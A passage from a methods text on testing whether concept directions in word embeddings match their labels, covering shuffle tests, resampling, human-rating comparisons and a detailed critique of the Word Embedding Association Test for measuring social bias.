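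Words for people who are neither men nor women need not lie between the male and female means. Suppose that the male mean is at (−1, 0), the female mean is at (1, 0), and the mean of a third set of words, such as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer", is at (0, 2). The third mean scores zero on the male–female line, exactly halfway, although it is further from both of the other means than they are from each other. The three means define a plane, so a second direction, from the midpoint of the male and female means to the third mean, would represent the difference that the male–female line does not capture. The corpus must use the words in the third set often enough to give them reliable vectors. Adding the pronoun "they" to that set would help little, since a static embedding gives its singular and plural uses the same vector.

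## Testing whether the direction matches its label

Even random lists of words give a direction, so a label such as "kindness" or "class" needs separate evidence. The simplest evidence is that the means of the two word sets are further apart than expected by chance.

### How long a difference arises by chance

Suppose that both sets come from the same population of words, so there is no real difference between them. Let V be the total within-set variance, meaning the average squared distance of a word from the population mean. The mean of n independent words has an expected squared distance of V/n from the population mean, and the mean of m words has one of V/m. The errors in the two means are independent, so their squares add:

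expected ‖m_A − m_B‖² = V(1/n + 1/m).

For word vectors of length one, V is roughly 1 minus the average cosine similarity between different words in the same set, so an average similarity of 0.4 gives a V of about 0.6. With eight words in each set, the squared length is then 0.6 × (1/8 + 1/8) = 0.15, which corresponds to a length of about 0.39.

The measured difference between the two means is the real difference plus a part due to chance. In a space of many dimensions, these two parts are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths roughly add. Suppose the measured difference has a length of 0.5, or a squared length of 0.25. Chance accounts for about 0.15 of that, which leaves 0.10 for the real difference, or a length of 0.32. The cosine between the measured direction and the real one is therefore about 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.63, an angle of 51 degrees. With 32 words in each set, the angle would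 fall to about 31 degrees.

Matched pairs need a different calculation, because the words in a pair share most of their meaning. For example, "man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so their offset has a squared length of 2 − 2 × 0.77 = 0.46. The average of eight offsets of that size in unrelated directions would have a length of about √(0.46/8) = 0.24. A length of 0.35 would then be well above chance, although it is below the 0.39 for unpaired words.

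A difference longer than chance still may not be the intended one. The table lists five further tests, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Test | What passing shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the extreme words | There is no obvious mistake | Whether the reader would have found a theme in any list |
| Leaving out each seed word | The words in each set share something that extends to a new member | What they share |
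| Shuffled and random sets | The result is unlikely to be chance | Whether a confounder produced it |
| Resampling the seed words | Similar words would give a similar direction | Whether these are the right kind of words |
| Human ratings of unused words | The scores follow people's judgments | Whether they follow a related concept instead |

### Reading the extreme words

The quickest check is to sort the vocabulary by projection score and read the words at each end, which is good at catching mistakes. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used surnames to represent ethnic groups and listed the occupations closest to each group in the Google News embedding. "Smith" headed the list for white Americans because it is also a common surname, so they left it out of their later calculations.

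The extreme words can also reveal a second concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the direction softball − football. "Pitcher" was at the softball end, but so were "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress", while "businessman" and "maestro" were at the football end. The researchers estimated that gender accounted for 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". A direction intended to compare the two sports would therefore also sort occupations by gender.

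In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) examined directions for valence (pleasantness), arousal (from calm to excited) and dominance (a sense of power or control). These directions came from human ratings instead of opposed word sets, but they can also be checked by looking at the words at each end. The valence direction was easy to recognise, running from "heinous" and "vile" to "stunning" and "wonderful". The low end of arousal included "shelf", "drawer" and "container", which are unexciting rather than calm. The results for personality traits were stranger. The introverted end of the extraversion direction consisted mainly of adverbs such as "efficiently" and "smoothly", which Plisiecki attributes to the corpus.

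A sensible-looking list of top-ranked words is weak evidence that a direction matches its label, because people find themes easily, especially when they already know the label. It helps to mix in lists from random directions and show them all, unlabeled, to someone who has not seen the seed words. The rank of a single word is also unreliable. In embeddings of historical texts, Garg and colleagues found that "hysterical" was among the five words most associated with women in 1920 but outside the top 100 in 1990. Yet in the Google News embedding, it was more strongly associated with women than "emotional" was. Garg and colleagues warn against dwelling on individual ranks.

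### Leaving out one seed word at a time

This test involves removing each seed word in turn, recomputing the direction from all the others, and checking which side of the midpoint the removed word falls on. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) describes a version that Lucy and colleagues used to check their seed words.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, "man" scored 1.9 from the midpoint when it was included in the calculation of the direction. When it is left out, its score falls to 1.1, which is still on the male side. The other three words also stay on their own sides.

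Random word sets can score well on coherence, but they have no such advantage in this test. If all the words are unrelated and their vectors are at right angles to each other, a removed word has a dot product of zero with the direction computed from the remaining words, so it doesn't lean towards its own set's side.

With matched pairs, it is better to remove both words from the word sets at once. If only "man" is removed, its similarity to "woman" pulls it towards the female side. With both removed, "man" should score higher than "woman" on the direction computed from the remaining words. Different forms of one word, such as "soft" and "softer", should also be removed together.

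Shared words can make a direction look more consistent than it is. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) defined each property of everyday objects by three words at each end, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny". They averaged all nine differences between the two ends, which gives the difference of means. On average, each difference had a cosine similarity of 0.533 with the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.095 for differences that belonged to another property. Shared words may account for part of the 0.533, because each difference has a word in common with four of the other eight.

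But each line shares a word with four of the other eight. Even six unrelated words, with vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, would give a cosine of 0.43. The lines for different properties generally have no such overlap, so the contrast between 0.533 and 0.095 exaggerates how well the words agree. Removing words instead of single lines would avoid the problem.

### Shuffled sets and random sets

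A shuffle test pools the words of both sets, deals them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and measures the distance between the new class means. There are 12,870 ways to deal 16 words into two sets of eight, so a computer can try them all or take a random sample. If k of N random deals give a difference at least as long as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

estimates how often chance alone would produce such a length. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, use this formula to compare directions between languages. Adding 1 to the count means that p is never zero.

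For matched pairs, the right comparison swaps the two words within randomly chosen pairs. With eight pairs, there are 256 ways to choose which pairs to swap, but swapping every pair only reverses the direction, so there are 128 distinct results. The smallest possible p is therefore 1/128, or about 0.008. With four pairs it would be 1/8, which is too large to rule out chance.

Sets drawn at random from the whole vocabulary are less useful for judging length, because random words scatter more widely than words on one topic, which increases V. If V is 0.9, the means of two random sets of eight typically differ by 0.47, which may be more than the difference between two good opposite sets. Random sets are a better baseline for how often left-out words fall on the correct side, or how well the scores agree with human ratings. The random words should be about as frequent as the real seed words,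 since frequency can itself create a direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used random vectors as a baseline for their gender offsets. Random words would be a more demanding comparison, because they share patterns of frequency and grammar that random vectors lack.

Neither kind of comparison checks the label. The earlier lists of shops and sports, for example, would easily pass a shuffle test.

### Resampling the seed words

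A direction can pass a shuffle test and still depend heavily on a few words. One way to check is to draw eight words from each set of eight with replacement, so that some words repeat and others are left out, then recompute the direction and record its angle from the original. This should be repeated perhaps 1,000 times, with matched words drawn as pairs.

In the example with a difference of length 0.5, the typical angle would be about 36 degrees. This is less than the true error of 51 degrees, because noise has already lengthened the original difference and so makes it look more stable than it is. A second list of words from another source gives a more realistic estimate. If the real difference has length δ, the cosine between directions from two independent lists of the same sizes is about

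δ² / (δ² + V(1/n + 1/m)).

In the example this is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4, so the two directions would be about 66 degrees apart.

Resampling also gives a range of scores for every other word. If the range for "surgeon" includes scores on both sides of the midpoint, the seed words are not enough to determine which side it belongs on.

The text itself is another source of uncertainty. In *The Geometry of Culture* (2019), Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans split a large collection of text from books into 20 parts, trained a separate embedding on each, and used the variation among them to calculate 90 per cent confidence intervals. Words that are rare or occur in very different contexts get wide intervals. This method keeps the seed words fixed, so it complements resampling them.

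### Ratings of class, gender and race

The strongest test compares projection scores with human ratings of words that were not used to define the direction. Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans to rate 59 words, such as "steak", on scales from 0 to 100. The scales ran from working class to upper class, from feminine to masculine, and from white to African American. The table shows the correlations between the average ratings and the projection scores in three embeddings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

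| Embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ngrams (books), word2vec | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News, word2vec | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Common Crawl (web pages), GloVe | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Gender was easy to recover from all three embeddings, and class was moderately easy. How well race could be recovered depended heavily on the embedding. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that this is because pairs such as black–white also represent colour, and because converting the books to lower case left only five pairs instead of seven. With 59 words, a correlation of 0.53 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.32 to 0.69, so the small differences in the class column are weak evidence that one embedding recovers class better than another.

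An overall correlation can also be high even when the direction scores some kinds of words poorly. The 59 words included occupations, foods, clothes and first names. Within each group, Kozlowski and colleagues took pairs of words with clearly different ratings and checked whether the Google News embedding ordered them as the ratings did. For race, it did so for 94.7 per cent of pairs of first names, such as "Jamal" and "Molly", but for only 51.5 per cent of pairs of occupations, where guessing would get 50 per cent right. The overall correlation of 0.75 for race is therefore no reason to trust the direction's racial scores for occupations.

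Scores from a single rich–poor pair had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the same survey's class ratings. Adding pairs raised the correlation by smaller and smaller amounts, and 10 pairs did about as well as 40. Pairing the words at random, or subtracting the mean of one word set from the mean of the other, made little difference, as the earlier algebra suggests.

Kozlowski and colleagues also used ratings from 1958, in which 30 students had placed several hundred words on 20 scales. For 349 of these words, they compared the ratings with the words' positions along the matching directions in an embedding of books from the 1950s. All 20 correlations were positive, and six were above 0.60, including those for kind–cruel, good–bad and true–false. Scales on which the students had put most words near the middle, such as rounded–angular, generally had weaker correlations.

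### Ratings of objects and people

Grand and colleagues tested whether the method works for properties such as size, danger and wetness. They ran 52 experiments, each with one category and one property, such as animals by size. In each, 25 people rated up to 50 items. The median correlation between the ratings and projection scores in GloVe was 0.47, and the middle half of the correlations lay between 0.21 and 0.65. First names by gender had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Cities by cost (−0.15) and professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors (−0.12) had the lowest.

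The raters mostly agreed with each other, so noisy ratings explain few of the failures. In 32 of the 52 experiments, the scores agreed with the ratings significantly better than when Grand and colleagues shuffled the scores among the items. This shows that the scores contain information about the ratings, but not that other seed words would have done worse. A more informative control used words from only one end of each scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge". The median correlation was only 0.06, which is good evidence that the subtraction matters.

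Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, asked 247 Americans to rate 57 words for people, such as "thug", "judge" and "child", on seventeen dimensions, including age, race, strength and association with medicine. They then compared these ratings, and ratings from three earlier studies, with scores from many combinations of embeddings, seed words and formulas. The average correlation was 0.32. It depended more on the concept than on the embedding or formula. For gender, the seed words also mattered a lot, and using the survey's own labels instead of "he" and "she" lowered the correlation by about 0.5.

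With the best method for each dimension, the embeddings ranked 74.9 per cent of the beliefs in the study's own survey correctly relative to other people's positions on the same scale. Accuracy was almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs and much lower near the middle. On the scale for Blackness, for example, the embedding placed "thug" and "criminal" correctly but not "liberal". Projection scores are therefore safer for identifying clear cases than for ranking words that people consider nearly neutral.

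### What a correlation depends on

The choice of test words can change a correlation even if the direction stays the same. Suppose that each score equals the human rating plus random error. If the ratings have a standard deviation of σ and the errors one of τ, the correlation is

σ / √(σ² + τ²).

The correlation between people's ratings of words and the words' scores on a direction is 0.89 when the ratings vary twice as much as the errors in the scores, but 0.45 when they vary half as much. A test list of very masculine and very feminine words will therefore make a gender direction look better than a list of ordinary occupations. Joseph and Morgan found a correlation of 0.91 between how much the ratings varied on a dimension and how accurately the embeddings reproduced them. They point out that a different choice of people to rate, with strong racial associations and weak gender ones, might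 have made race look easier to measure than gender.

A direction's agreement with human ratings should also be compared with a baseline. Erk and Apidianaki reused the ratings from Grand and colleagues and measured how often each method put two words in the correct order. GloVe directions built from seed words ordered 64 per cent of pairs correctly and random scores 49 per cent, but ranking the words by frequency alone got 58 per cent. When words were ordered by complexity, frequency got 65 per cent and the seed-word directions 74 per cent. Some of a direction's apparent success may therefore come from word frequency.

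A direction can also agree with ratings of its labeled concept because of a related concept. Plisiecki scored 27 emotions for valence and dominance, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. A dominance direction could therefore agree with dominance ratings largely because people find power pleasant. If the valence scores predict those ratings as well as the dominance scores do, the label "dominance" is poorly supported.

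### Using ratings to find the direction

Ratings can also replace the word sets. The supervised semantic differential uses linear regression to predict ratings from word vectors, usually after reducing the vectors to fewer dimensions. The direction is the vector of regression coefficients, scaled to length one. Because the regression accounts for how the vectors are spread out, this direction is more like the normal to a linear classifier's boundary than a difference of means.

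Plisiecki fitted directions to ratings of 13,915 English words. The fitted scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. These correlations were measured on the same words used to fit the directions, so they are not comparable with the results for unused words. Researchers must also choose how many dimensions to keep, and *Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD* (2026) warns that keeping too many can make the direction noisy or unstable. Plisiecki chose the number partly by how easy the results were to interpret, so sensible-looking words at the ends of a direction are weaker evidence that it matches its label.

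Sikora and colleagues fitted directions separately to English and Polish ratings. Predicted and actual valence correlated at 0.77 in English and 0.81 in Polish. In embeddings aligned so that translations lie close together, the cosine similarity between the English and Polish directions was 0.87 to 0.89 for valence and 0.64 to 0.72 for dominance. Because the words, raters and texts were all different, the valence similarity is much stronger evidence for a shared direction than any result from one list. Sikora and colleagues caution that some of the differences between languages came from peculiarities of the corpora.

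A direction fitted only to ratings is unreliable when there are few of them. Most of the categories that Erk and Apidianaki used had about 50 words, while the vectors had 300 dimensions. Directions fitted to all the ratings matched them perfectly, even when the researchers had scrambled the ratings. On words left out of the fit, the method put only 54 per cent of pairs in the correct order.

Combining the ratings with the seed words raised the accuracy from 64 to 80 per cent. Accuracy rose by an average of 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of cases where the seed words had done worst, but by only 1.7 points in the fifth where they had done best. For example, the seed words alone ranked "ant" as the third largest of 13 animals, after "mammoth" and "whale". Adding the ratings moved it down to eighth. The ratings did not improve GloVe directions for formality, where the seed words already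 worked well.

Erk and Apidianaki fitted a separate direction for each category, so their results do not show that a direction fitted to one category, such as the sizes of animals, would also work for another, such as cities.

### Definitions, stereotypes and facts

The meaning of agreement with human ratings can depend on what people rated. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". They kept the 50 most common female and 50 most common male suggestions of each kind. They then classified each word by which member of a pair, such as "she" and "he", was closer to it. The table shows the accuracy for four of their ten pairs.

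| Pair | Gendered by definition | Gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |

The direction from "Mary" and "John" did better than the one from "woman" and "man" on stereotypes but much worse on definitions. Which pair is better depends on what the direction is for. A strongly female score for "sewing" is an error if the label means "refers to women" but correct if it means "people associate this with women". The label should therefore specify which meaning is intended, and the test words should match it.

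Bolukbasi and colleagues also had ten people judge whether occupations were stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. These judgments had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' scores on the she–he direction. The result concerns stereotypes, since an occupation such as "nurse" has no gender by definition. Scores from word2vec and GloVe agreed more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.81. However, two embeddings can share the same errors, so comparing them can't replace checking the scores against people's judgments.

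A gender direction that predicts stereotypes well may still be a poor guide to who does a job. Garg and colleagues measured how much closer each occupation was to the mean of one gender's word set than to the other's, and compared this measure with stereotype ratings and with women's actual share of each occupation. The stereotype ratings accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the measure, and women's share for 41 per cent. When they put both into one regression, only the stereotype ratings remained significant.

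Joseph and Morgan report that Garg and colleagues found correlations of 0.65 for gender but only 0.15 for ethnicity. In the 2017 version of Garg and colleagues' paper, 0.65 is the correlation between the embedding measure and the stereotype ratings after adjusting both for women's actual share of each occupation. Because of this adjustment, comparing 0.65 with 0.15 gives only a rough idea of how much harder ethnicity is to measure.

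Erk and Apidianaki note that the value of human ratings depends on the field. Ratings are central evidence for cognitive scientists, who study what people think, but social scientists cannot accept crowd ratings without question because the raters may hold the biases under study.

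## Measuring how two concepts are related

The angle between two concept directions indicates whether the concepts vary together in an embedding. Suppose the direction from female to male is (0.6, 0, 0.8), as in the earlier example, and the direction from unpleasant to pleasant is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Both directions have length one, so 0.48 is also the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 61 degrees. Moving a word one unit in the male direction raises its pleasantness score by 0.48. If the cosine were zero, the move would not change the pleasantness score.

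A small cosine is weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated, because noise in the word sets pulls the cosine towards zero. In an earlier example, two sets of eight words gave a direction whose cosine with the true one was 0.63. If both directions are that noisy and their errors are unrelated, a true cosine of 0.3 will be measured as about 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.3 = 0.12. Two random directions in 300 dimensions can have a cosine that large by chance.

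Most studies of bias in embeddings instead report the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which is closely related to this angle.

### From reaction times to word vectors

WEAT is modelled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. Participants in the IAT label words as quickly as they can. They are much faster when told to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than when told to do the reverse. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people link the concepts.

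Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Their test needs four word sets. The two target sets, X and Y, contain the words under study, such as flowers and insects. The two attribute sets, A and B, define the scale, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The test has four steps:

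1. Calculate an association score for each target word w, which is its average cosine similarity with the words in A minus its average cosine similarity with the words in B:

   s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b).

2. Add up the scores in X and subtract the sum of the scores in Y. This is the test statistic.

3. Calculate the effect size:

   d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / (standard deviation of the scores of all words in X and Y).

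4. Pool the target words, split them into two equal sets in every possible way, and find the proportion of splits with a larger test statistic than the real one. This permutation test gives the p-value.

The permutation test keeps the attribute sets fixed, so the p-value accounts for chance in the choice of target words but not in the choice of attribute words.

Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, using word lists from published IAT studies. The table compares their effect sizes with those from the IAT studies.

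| Targets | Attributes | IAT, people | WEAT, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Male and female names | Career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
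| Mathematics and arts | Male and female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts | Male and female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental and physical disease | Temporary and permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |

All eight associations were in the same direction as in people, and the researchers found similar results with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They also tested names from an experiment in which employers received nearly 5,000 identical résumés. Applicants with European American names had been 50 per cent more likely to get an interview, and in GloVe those names were also closer to pleasant words.

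The numbers in the last two columns are not comparable, because an IAT effect size reflects variation among people and a WEAT effect size reflects variation among words. An earlier version of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), compares WEAT to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how individuals differ. The 1.81 for careers therefore doesn't mean that the stereotype is stronger in GloVe than in people.

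### WEAT as a dot product

As noted earlier, if all word vectors have length one, a word's average cosine similarity with A minus its average with B equals its dot product with the difference of the class means:

s(w, A, B) = w · (m_A − m_B).

Averaging this over X gives m_X · (m_A − m_B), and averaging over Y gives m_Y · (m_A − m_B). Subtracting one from the other gives

mean score in X − mean score in Y = (m_X − m_Y) · (m_A − m_B).

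The numerator of the effect size is therefore the dot product of two differences of means, which equals the cosine between the two concept directions multiplied by the lengths of the differences. So WEAT compares two concept directions, although using it doesn't require calculating either one. For vectors of other lengths, the result holds once each vector is scaled to length one, because cosine similarity ignores length.

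Chance errors in the two differences cancel out on average in this dot product. The cosine of the angle between the differences tends to come out too close to zero, because chance errors make both differences longer and the cosine divides by their lengths.

The effect size also divides by a standard deviation. Each association score is the word's projection score multiplied by the length of m_A − m_B. That length appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The effect size is therefore the difference between the target sets' average projection scores, measured in standard deviations. Swapping the targets with the attributes leaves the dot product unchanged but usually changes the effect size, because the standard deviation then comes from different words.

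### An example with four words

Suppose "rose" and "tulip" have association scores of 0.10 and 0.06 with pleasantness, and "wasp" and "flea" have scores of 0.02 and −0.02. The flowers average 0.08 and the insects 0, so the gap is 0.08. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.0447 (dividing by four, not three), which gives an effect size of 0.08 / 0.0447 = 1.79.

There are six ways to split four words into a first and a second pair. The real split has a gap of 0.08, and the others have gaps of 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04 and −0.08. Only one split in six reaches the real value, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. Even a nearly maximal effect size is weak evidence with so few words. (The original formula counts only splits that exceed the real value, which would make p zero here.)

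Dividing all four scores by ten reduces the gap to 0.008 and the standard deviation to 0.0045, but the effect size is still 1.79. The effect size measures the gap relative to the standard deviation, so a large value doesn't mean the two sets are far apart.

The effect size cannot exceed 2 when the target sets are equal in size. The scores within each pair have a standard deviation of only 0.02, so the gap of 0.08 is four times as large. But the denominator uses all four scores, so a larger gap also makes the denominator larger. If the gap is r times the standard deviation within the sets, then

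d = r / √(1 + r²/4),

which approaches 2 as r grows. The usual labels for effect sizes, such as 0.8 for "large", normally refer to r, so they do not carry over exactly to WEAT.

The effect size also largely determines the p-value. With N target words in two equal sets, random splits give effect sizes with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2/√(N − 1). For the 16 words in the mathematics and arts test, the standard deviation is 0.52. The test's effect size of 1.06 is therefore about 2.05 standard deviations above zero, and a normal curve gives a probability of 0.02 for an effect at least that large. Caliskan and colleagues reported 0.018. According to *Supplementary Materials for: On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), they also used a normal curve, fitted to 100,000 random splits, rather than counting every split. Their smallest p-values, such as 10⁻⁸, therefore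 depend on the far tail of that curve.

### How 0.029 and 0.610 can describe the same concepts

Aboagye and colleagues compared eight male and eight female words with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant ones in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The dot product for gender and pleasantness was 0.029, which suggests almost no relation, but the WEAT effect size was 0.610, which looks substantial.

The two results are compatible because the effect size divides a small gap by a small standard deviation. If 0.029 is the gap in average association, the standard deviation is 0.029 / 0.610, or about 0.048. If 0.029 is instead the cosine between two directions of length one, the gap is even smaller. For example, if both differences of means have length 0.5, the gap is about 0.007 and the standard deviation about 0.012. The cosine is more likely, because the paper also reports a dot product of 0.82 for gendered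 words and gendered names, close to the 0.809 that Dev and Phillips found for directions of length one.

With an effect size of 0.610, the two sets' scores still overlap a lot. If the scores in each set follow a bell curve, a random word from the higher-scoring gender will score above a random word from the other only about two times in three. About 12 per cent of random splits of the 16 target words would give an effect size at least this large in the same direction, so 0.610 is weak evidence that gender and pleasantness are related in this embedding.

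Aboagye and colleagues also built lists of 100 words, which gave a higher dot product (0.073) and a smaller effect size (0.334) for the same two concepts. The smaller effect size is stronger evidence, because random splits of 200 words would reach it only about one time in 100. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, since the lists contain near-duplicates such as "brother" and "brothers". The table shows the results for all eight pairs of concepts that they tested with the long lists.

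| Two concepts | Dot product | WEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered words; gendered names | 0.82 | 1.67 |
| Gendered names; career and family | 0.46 | 1.69 |
| Gendered words; career and family | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Career and family; achievement and anxiety | 0.33 | 1.54 |
| Gendered words; achievement and anxiety | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Career and family; pleasant and unpleasant | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Gendered names; pleasant and unpleasant | 0.12 | 1.11 |
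| Gendered words; pleasant and unpleasant | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The dot product and the effect size often rank pairs of concepts differently. Names and pleasantness have a third of the dot product of gendered words and careers, but a larger effect size. A plausible reason is that first names are otherwise similar, so their scores vary little within each set. Gendered words include "monk", "bull", "witch" and "landlady", which differ in many ways besides gender.

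### Small lists and the choice of words

Ethayarajh and colleagues criticise WEAT using the extreme case of one word in each target set. The standard deviation is then always half the gap between the two words' association scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. In their example, "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "woman" and "man". Both results have a p-value of zero.

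Those p-values come from counting only splits that exceed the real one. Two words can be split in only two ways, so counting the real split as well would give a p-value of 0.5. The examples show that WEAT is useless with single words, but they don't show that results from sets of 25 or 32 words are accidents. Caliskan and colleagues used sets of words because comparisons between individual words are noisy.

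The choice of words is a more serious problem. Taking lists from earlier studies, as Caliskan and colleagues did, prevents researchers from adjusting the lists until they get the result they want, but those lists may not suit a different text or language. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) extended WEAT to 24 languages and compared machine translations of the lists with versions prepared by native speakers. In German, gender bias was statistically significant with the machine translations, but not with human translations that also included gendered forms and extra German words. The paper also replaced the sums in the test statistic with means to allow target sets of different sizes, since one English word may have several translations.

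Even different samples from the same list can give different results. Aboagye and colleagues randomly split their long lists for gender and pleasantness in half ten times and found an average effect size of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Differences in word frequency can also produce an effect size for neutral words, as discussed earlier.

### What the effect size hides

A stronger association can lower the effect size. In the four-word example, raising the score of "rose" from 0.10 to 0.30 increases the gap from 0.08 to 0.18. But the standard deviation rises by a larger factor, so the effect size falls from 1.79 to 1.45. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) explains that the effect size is higher when scores within each set are uniform. In an example with six occupations from *The SAME score* (2022), keeping only strongly stereotyped ones, such as "footballer"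 and "nurse", does not affect the effect size as one would expect of a measure of the amount of bias.

The effect size can also be zero when individual words have strong associations. Suppose each target set contains one word with a score of 0.2 and another with a score of −0.2. The averages are equal, so the WEAT effect size is zero. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that a zero effect size does not guarantee that the target words are free of bias. It also proves that the scores of single words are not comparable across attribute sets. This follows from the dot-product formula, because a word's score can never exceed the length of m_A − m_B, and that length varies between pairs of attribute sets.

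A single number also doesn't show which words are responsible. An effect size of 1.5 for flowers and insects could arise because flowers are close to pleasant words, because insects are close to unpleasant ones, or both.

Caliskan and colleagues used WEAT to show that associations exist, and it does that reasonably well when the sets are large enough. *The SAME score* notes that later papers used it to compare amounts of bias between embeddings, which is a different task. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by reporting the effect size, the gap in average association, and the average similarity between each target set and each attribute set. A plot of the individual scores would show any words that dominate the result.

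### Does WEAT predict bias in applications?

Researchers often distinguish intrinsic bias, which is in a model's representations, from extrinsic bias, which is in what a system does with them. WEAT measures intrinsic bias. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a simple case in which intrinsic bias leads directly to extrinsic bias. A program rates film reviews by adding up each word's association with positive and negative words. Because European American names have more pleasant associations in the embedding, replacing an African American actor's name in a review with a European American one would raise the review's rating.

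Most applications train another system on top of the embedding, and that system may ignore an association or amplify it. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT predicts bias in the application. They created embeddings with different levels of bias, used them in applications, and compared WEAT scores with differences in the applications' performance. One application worked out which person a pronoun refers to, where a biased system makes more errors when someone's job is unusual for their gender. Another detected hate speech, where the measure of bias was the difference in performance between tweets targeting men and tweets targeting women (*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, 2024).

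In a comparison of hundreds of trained models, WEAT scores did not correlate with bias in the application in most cases, and no reliable correlation held across settings (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026). This is strong evidence against using a WEAT score instead of testing the application itself.

The absence of a correlation is weaker evidence that associations in embeddings have no effect on applications. A test of careers and family may have little to do with how well a program detects hate speech against women, so the result may partly reflect a mismatch between the two measures. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise attributes conflicting findings in later research to the use of different metrics for the two kinds of bias.

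Results for language models are mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some studies found weak or negligible correlations when models were trained further for a particular task, while others found stronger ones when models were only given instructions or when they wrote summaries. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) tested a bias score based on how a model represents concepts internally. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, the score correlated positively with every measure of biased behaviour in the study, and at 0.79 and 0.73 with effect sizes from a version of WEAT for sentences. These results concern a different score and only a few models, so they do not overturn the earlier finding about WEAT. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) concludes from research on both kinds of measure that intrinsic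 measures are not enough to predict how bias will appear in a model's output.

The IAT has a similar limitation. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a study by Lee (2016), in which people's implicit bias did not predict how cooperatively they behaved in a laboratory.

### What a non-zero result means

If a result is larger than chance would explain and holds up with other word lists, the vectors of one target set are closer, relative to the other set, to one group of attribute words. This conclusion applies only to the embedding tested. The association may come from the text, word frequency or the training method.

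Words that are associated in the vectors usually occur in similar contexts, but this does not necessarily mean that the writers approve of the link. For example, a newspaper that often reports on discrimination may use a group's name near unpleasant words because it is describing what happened to the group.

To separate gender associations in the text from those added by training, Ethayarajh and colleagues developed a measure based on the dot product of each unscaled word vector with the first principal component of the differences between gendered word pairs. They could compare this measure with the value expected from word counts in the training text. On average, skip-gram did not make most words more gendered than they were in the text, but it did exaggerate the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse" and words gendered by definition, such as "queen". A large WEAT result for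 stereotyped occupations may therefore overstate the association in the text.

Conclusions about society need evidence from outside the text. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender associations of 50 occupations and the percentage of women in each, using American employment statistics. Garg and colleagues used another embedding and found a corresponding correlation of only about 0.64, so not all embeddings match employment this closely. Even a strong correlation doesn't show whether the text reflects who does each job or what people believe about it, since the two are usually correlated.

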